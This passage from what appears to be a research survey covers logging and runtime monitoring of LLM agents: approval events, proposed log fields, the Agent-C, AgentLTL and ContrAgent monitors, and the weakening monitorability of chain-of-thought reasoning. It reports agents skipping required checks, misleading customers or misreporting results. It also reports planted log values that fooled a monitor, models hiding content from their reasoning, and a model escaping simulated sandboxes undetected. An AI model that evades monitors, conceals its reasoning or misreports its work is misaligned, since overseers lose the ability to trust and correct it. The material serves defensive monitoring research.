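Kekatos and colleagues tested this by planting such values in runs that the monitor had flagged. The alarm disappeared in 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs. They then changed the rule so that a recipient counts as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself made. With this change, none of the planted values suppressed the alarm, and the rates on the original runs stayed the same. The new rule still can't help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

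Detection and false-alarm rates on unaltered logs can't show whether a logged value is trustworthy. Each field the monitor relies on needs a separate test in which someone tries to falsify its value.

### Where approvals can occur

The approvals may be missing because the benchmarks don't record them or because nobody gave any. Kekatos and colleagues looked for them in tool names and the text of users' messages, and added a fourth benchmark, τ-bench, for comparison. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must get confirmation before it changes an order or a booking.

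| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the harmful step or data change | 0 | 3 (0.6%) | 1,039 (52.5%) |

A user can approve a proposal only in a turn that comes after the agent has made it. Each of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs has exactly one user message, at the start, so a better search would find no approvals and an extra field for recording them would stay empty.

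STAC has later turns. A strict search of the users' text found permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only three. The attacks insert that step without going back to the user.

τ-bench has no approval tool either, and its approvals are sentences in the conversation. Each of the 1,039 follows a message in which the agent made no tool call, as one would expect of a reply to a proposal. So approvals are common when the rules of a benchmark require them and a user is there to give them. Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure detection on τ-bench, because its runs have no attack labels. They suggest that a benchmark with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's labels would be the most useful addition.

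The count doesn't measure how often agents obeyed the rule. Roughly 1,756 of the τ-bench runs (about 88.7%) contain a change to the data, and about 700 of those have no recognised approval. In some of these the agent may have acted without asking, and in others the customer may have agreed in words that the search missed. A sentence such as "yes, go ahead" also doesn't name the order it refers to. A person reading the conversation can usually work out which order is meant, but someone has to turn the sentence into an event before a monitor can use it.

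τ-bench's own score can't settle it either. It compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information, and Yao and colleagues warn that an agent could earn full marks for a return the customer never confirmed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar case from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. The agent cancelled a booking and received the full reward, although the sequence of tool calls, the only evidence of the omission, shows that it skipped a required check that the cancellation had gone through.

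*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and found that 27% to 78% of reported successes broke a rule or misled the customer. The judgments were based on the whole conversation and the company's policy. A log of tool calls and arguments would not be enough, because many of the violations are false statements to the customer. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, so these figures are less certain than a formal monitor's verdicts would be.

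Deployed agents can record approvals as events. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can export an event for every permission decision, with the time, the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the decision, and its source. The event for the tool's result has the same identifier, so a monitor can match each action with its approval.

Even this log merges some events that a requirement may need to distinguish. If the source of a decision is "config", the call may have matched a company policy, a saved rule or a permission that the user gave earlier in the session, and the log doesn't show which. By default, the log also records a shell command only as a call to "Bash", so a monitor can establish that a person approved a command but not that the command deleted a file.

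### Twelve proposed fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event. For each field, the table gives one requirement that needs it. The examples for timestamp, source, session_id and trust_domain follow rules given by Kekatos and colleagues, and the one for state_before comes from the policy in τ-bench.

| Field | A requirement that needs it |
|---|---|
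| timestamp | The consent for an export is less than 24 hours old |
| actor | A person, not the agent, gives the approval |
| tool | Only the account system can make a payee known |
| action | The agent deletes nothing without approval |
| object | The approval is for the same file that the agent deletes |
| recipient | Payments go only to known payees |
| source | The payee comes from a lookup that the agent made |
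| approval_id | Each deletion has its own approval |
| session_id | The payee was known before the session began |
| state_before | The agent exchanges an order only after its delivery |
| state_after | A deletion removes the approved file and nothing else |
| trust_domain | Text from outsiders can't make a payee known |

The three attack benchmarks record tools and actions, and they identify objects and recipients in some runs. None records wall-clock times, approval or session identifiers, states, or trust domains, although most of this information is available to the software that runs the agent. AgentDojo, for instance, already compares the data before and after each run to decide whether an attack succeeded, but its published logs omit these states.

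Kekatos and colleagues compiled the schema, which they call minimal, from the gaps they had found. They did not compute a minimum set in the sense of the earlier sections, so some fields may be redundant. If each tool does only one thing, the tool determines the action, and if only the agent changes the data, state_before repeats the state_after of the previous change. Checking that each file deletion has an approval for that file requires only action, object and approval_id, provided the log is in the right order.

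The schema may also lack fields that some rules need. One of the stricter rules ties an approval to the exact payee and amount, but none of the twelve fields records an amount. Tying an answer to its lookup requires a call identifier, which the schema also lacks unless the source field contains one.

Twelve fields have only 4,096 subsets, so a program could test them all without the search methods described earlier. Deciding what to test them against is harder. Someone first has to settle on a list of requirements, and also on a model of the agent if the monitor is to infer unlogged values from logged ones.

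Other proposals start from different requirements and arrive at different fields:

- *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) has eight fields, one of which records which agent delegated a task to which. Its approval field includes the approver's identity and the prompt that the approver saw. In production, it should also carry a signature that ties the approval to the specific action. That would prevent the mistake with confirm_for_deletion.
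- *Agents as Software* (2026) requires a confirmation event, such as confirm_exchange, before the agent commits an exchange. It also treats each logged fact as valid only for a time, because later events can make it out of date.
- *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) asks whether protected data left a company's systems. To answer this, a log must record the category of the data and whether the channel crosses the company's boundary. A log that shows only that the agent sent something would look the same either way.
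- *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, adds checkpoints and rollback targets, which help people to repair a run after a violation.
- *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares the data before and after a run with the approved actions in the log. A change without a matching entry means that the agent bypassed the approval step, and an entry without a matching change means that the log is wrong.

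Engineers can also design an agent's events for monitoring from the start. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds the MonPoly monitor into two frameworks for running groups of agents. Each agent may perform only actions from a fixed list and must send messages with named, typed fields instead of free text. Engineers can then require, for example, that an agent contact patients only if another agent has queried the patient database within the past hour. MonPoly checks each action before the agent carries it out.

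Cui and colleagues tested their design on three applications they had set up themselves. Kekatos and colleagues count 20 artificial queries for each application. No attack succeeded, agents still completed most of their tasks, and the checks added 4.87% to the running time on average. The design avoids guessing events from tool names, but it suits agents with narrow, predictable roles better than a general assistant that has to act on whatever its user writes.

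## Tool state, event order and written reasoning as things to log (2025–2026)

A list of tool calls can show that an agent looked up a customer before opening an order, but not that the order belongs to that customer, because only the shop's database links orders to their owners. The log must include more than tool calls to check this, or to check requirements that depend on what a tool returned, what one agent had learned from another, or why an agent acted.

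### Looking up facts before a call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. Agent-C uses the specification to determine which facts it must look up for that check.

One of their rules comes from the online shop in τ-bench, where the agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. For the tool get_order_details, and for customers who identify themselves by email, the specification has these parts:

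| Condition | What the monitor reads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to open order o | Tool name and order number | The proposed call |
| The agent has already called find_user_id_by_email | Tool name | An earlier call |
| That lookup found a customer | Output of the lookup | An earlier result |
| Order o belongs to that customer | Owner of o | A query, order_belongs_to |
| Order o exists | Yes or no | A query, exists_order |

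The tools' developers supply the queries, which read the database without changing it. Agent-C goes through the specification and notes which queries it needs for each tool. When the agent proposes to open an order, the check has four steps:

1. Agent-C runs both queries with the order number from the call.
2. It adds the call and the answers to a copy of the log.
3. It translates the log and the specification into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the specification.
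4. If one could, the tool runs. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another.

Agent-C therefore blocks a call exactly when running it would make the verdict "violated". In one test case, customer Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives her order number. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether agents follow a written policy, opens the order and discloses its details without checking who she is. Agent-C rejects the call to open the order because no customer lookup came before it. After a successful lookup, Agent-C allows the call if the database lists that customer as the order's owner.

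The queries for each tool form an observation set computed from a requirement, but Agent-C takes them directly from the specification and doesn't look for a smaller set. If order_belongs_to returns no owner for an order that doesn't exist, exists_order is redundant. A dynamic observer could also skip both queries when the agent has never looked the customer up, since the call fails anyway. Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write specifications from the policy text. These worked as well as the handwritten ones but tended to contain unnecessary checks.

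A set of observations derived from a specification can miss whatever the specification omits. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C queries the database to check whether the requested method is the original one. For gift cards, the published condition only tests whether the payment identifier contains "gift_card", which doesn't establish that the card exists. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, the monitor needs another query.

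Approvals are a weak point too. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records the customer's approval. If the agent calls this tool itself, the entry shows only that the agent reported an approval. The queries also depend on no other process changing the data. If a second agent edits an order between the query and the call, the recorded answer is out of date.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 tasks in each setting in which a user tries to make the agent break a rule. With Agent-C, every model followed the encoded rules in every run and completed none of the harmful tasks. The other results, in percent, were:

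| Setting and model | Rules followed without Agent-C | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Harmful tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 29.4 |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 3.9 |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 | 13.7 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 11.8 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 2.0 |
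| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 | 5.9 |

Agent-C blocks whatever its specification forbids, so its perfect compliance doesn't show that the specification matches the written policy. The completion rates are more informative, and they rose in all six cases. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so part of the rise probably comes from tasks that the agent used to finish while breaking a rule. With Qwen3-32B, the average time for an ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

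### Results, permissions and the end of a run

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. It also keeps totals, such as the number of tokens used. The benchmark has 12 kinds of task with simple arithmetic tools. Its requirements concern which tools the agent calls, with what arguments, how often and in what order.

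The final answer was a poor substitute for this record. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. When the monitor blocked a forbidden call once and issued a warning, five of the seven models followed the procedures better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score, for example, rose from 0.60 to 0.87 out of 1.

One of Elkoussy and Perez's requirements is that every identifier, file path or number in the agent's answer has appeared in the output of some tool, so checking it requires logging the full text of tool results. They tested this with questions about where 16 Python projects define certain functions and classes. Under the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers met the requirement. They suspect that models often answer from memory. This fits the drop in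 correct answers across the models, from 52% to 24%, as the projects became less popular, though the projects also differed in size and complexity.

An answer can meet the requirement even if the tool outputs don't support it. A refusal that contains nothing to check meets the requirement trivially. A language model that read the complete logs judged 6.4% of the answers to be supported, while 20.9% met the formal requirement.

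*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each requirement into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. Its system, ContrAgent, tracks tool calls, arguments and call counts for the agent, and tool results, user input and permissions for the environment.

Suppose a contract assumes that a policy service returns a valid refund limit and requires the agent to stay within it. In one run, the service returns a limit of $42 and the agent tries to refund $50. ContrAgent reports "fail" because the agent has broken its guarantee. In another run, the service returns an invalid reply and the agent tries the same refund. ContrAgent reports "idle" because the assumption has failed. If the log omits the service's reply, the two runs look the same. ContrAgent blocks the call in both, so logging the reply matters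 mainly for finding out what went wrong.

Xiao and colleagues evaluated ContrAgent on four benchmarks:

- **SOPBench** tests whether agents follow operating procedures in seven areas of customer service. ContrAgent raised correct blocking of forbidden tasks from 32% to 98%, while completion of permitted tasks stayed almost the same, at 90% instead of 91%. A second language model acting as a guard also reached 98%, but completion fell to 24%.
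- In a replay of **AgentDojo** runs from 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.
- On **R-Judge**, ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe.
- On **τ²-bench**, ContrAgent checked 37 policy rules that it could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. Xiao and colleagues left out rules that depend on facts in the database, which Agent-C's queries are designed to supply.

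The AgentDojo result depends on information that a deployed monitor may lack. ContrAgent blocks an action if its target appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message, unless the target is legitimate for the task. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a more detailed log of tool calls would not reveal them. Some of these only distracted the agent, and others made it put the harmful content in its written reply.

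On τ²-bench, 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A monitor needs the agent's messages and the boundaries between turns to check this rule.

Better observation doesn't help when a rule is missing. ContrAgent detected 75.1% of the violations in 5,435 unsafe recorded runs from SOPBench. When Xiao and colleagues gave it perfect information about the most influential fact in the log, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, detection rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to gaps in their library of contracts.

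The three systems compare as follows:

| System | What it records | Some rules it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Calls, arguments, results, and answers to database queries just before each call | Conditions on the results of future calls |
| AgentLTL | Calls, arguments, results, positions and totals | Timing, privacy and coordination between agents |
| ContrAgent | Calls, arguments, results, messages, permissions and counts | Harm in free text that no pattern matches |

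All three also record when a run ends, so they can report violations of liveness requirements such as "after every search, the agent eventually cites a source". If the agent crashes before the log records the end, the monitor can't distinguish a missing citation from a late one.

### What one agent knew about another

When several agents work in parallel, the order of entries in a shared log can be misleading. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives an example in which one agent tests a code change and another, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The test agent reports that the required tests have passed. It then finds a failure and sends a second report, but the Committer merges the change before that report arrives.

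A log sorted by the time of sending shows the failure before the merge. Whether the merge is a violation depends on the requirement:

- "Nobody merges a change after a test has failed." The run violates this. To establish it, the monitor needs to know which event came first, so it needs timestamps from clocks that agree closely enough.
- "The Committer doesn't merge a change after learning of a failed test." The run satisfies this so far. To establish it, the monitor needs to know which messages the Committer had received.

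The second requirement depends on causal order. One event comes causally before another if the same agent performed both and the first came earlier, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. The failure and the merge have no such connection, so causal order can't show which happened first. Timestamps can show that, but timestamps on sent messages don't show what the Committer knew. To check both requirements, a log must contain timestamps, receipts, and an identifier linking each receipt to its message.

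Bollig's monitor tracks causal order at runtime using a standard vector clock. Each agent keeps a count for every agent in the group, including itself, and attaches all its counts to each message it sends. Its count for another agent shows how many of that agent's events could have influenced its own state. When an agent receives a message, it compares each of its counts with the one in the message and keeps the higher value, then adds one to its count for itself to record the receipt.

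Suppose the test agent's first four events are recording the pass, sending the first report, recording the failure, and sending the second report. After receiving the first report, the Committer has a count of 2 for the test agent. The failure is event 3, so the Committer can't have information about it yet. The second report would raise the count to 4.

The log needs the content of the reports as well. A test result justifies a merge only if it concerns the version that the Committer is about to merge, and only if no later failure or new round of tests has replaced it. In Bollig's logic, the condition on the test agent's latest known state is

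(status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S (status = passed).

The operator S means "since", so the first condition holds if the tests passed at some point and the status has not been "failed" or "pending" since then. A separate condition compares the version that the test agent examined with the proposed one. Messages carry the version and the truth values of these conditions along with the counts, so the Committer doesn't have to reconstruct the test agent's history.

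Bollig proves that each agent's monitor computes the correct value for what that agent can know, and has checked the main proof in the proof assistant Lean. For the code review example, which has four agents, the monitor took at most 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send the data, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with 16 conditions, going from two agents to 32 increased the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message.

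### Intent and concealment

Some requirements concern the reasons for an action, such as a rule that an agent must not do poor work on purpose. Suppose one agent overlooks a bug in a program, and another notices the same bug and deliberately leaves it there. If both make the same tool calls and get the same results, even a complete log of their actions is not enough to tell the two runs apart.

Concealment sometimes leaves more evidence. If an agent reports that all tests passed but the log contains a failed test, a monitor can compare the report with the result, much as AgentLTL compares answers with tool outputs. The comparison can show that the report is false, but not that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

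Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can log this text, known as the chain of thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors with access to the reasoning detect misbehaviour better than those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, cautions that such monitors miss some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change.

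There are now signs of such a change. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives figures from three of the tests.

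Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A log of written reasoning can therefore omit much of the work behind an answer.

AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this was still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words. Earlier OpenAI tests had found that models had surprisingly little control of this kind. AISI's result applies to models given explicit instructions and doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

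Researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

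OpenAI also reports from its own tests that the reasoning of its Astra model contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The online commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this finding from OpenAI's system card.

### Why this evidence is statistical

This research uses "monitorable" in a different sense from runtime verification. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. In runtime verification, a requirement is either monitorable with a given log or it isn't.

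Written reasoning can't give conclusive verdicts on requirements about intent. A language model that writes harmless reasoning may still have had a bad intention it didn't write down, and one that writes incriminating reasoning may have considered an option and then rejected it. The monitor is also often another language model, which may misread the text. A system model could make the verdicts conclusive only if it specified which intentions can accompany which text, and nobody has such a model.

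Researchers can measure how often a monitor is right in test runs where they know the answer. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a score called g-mean², usually defined as the share of bad runs that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless runs that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of harmless ones would score 0.72. The team also released a method that makes some of its estimates less sensitive to test cases dominated by noise.

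Such a score describes a set of test runs. Applying it to a single log requires assuming that the agent behaves like the tested models, and the AISI results show that this behaviour can vary considerably between models. Fischer's confidence score for stochastic systems also allows for errors, but under its assumptions the verdict is guaranteed to become correct eventually, whereas a verdict based on reading a model's reasoning has no such guarantee.

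The log could also include measurements of a model's internal activity. These have the same limitation if researchers have to learn from examples which patterns accompany which intentions. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI was not using such methods as a backup for reading its model's reasoning, but was investing more in alternatives.

None of this weakens verdicts about actions, because they don't depend on what the agent wrote beforehand.

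### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Legislators also decide what AI systems must log. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) observe that the European Union's AI Act creates a demand for auditable evidence. Article 12 of the Act requires logging in high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. It covers an agent only if the agent's intended use is high-risk.

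In the version adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires that these systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation

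The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

Article 12 gives three purposes for logging but doesn't define when a log is sufficient, so two engineers could reasonably choose different events for the same system. An observation set, by contrast, starts from a precise requirement. A log can serve all three purposes in general and still omit an event that a particular requirement depends on.

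For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 12 does give a minimum list. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Another article of the Act generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The minimum list isn't enough to check this rule, because it includes neither the time of each confirmation nor any action taken on the match. A monitor would need the log to record both confirmations and the action in the order they happened.
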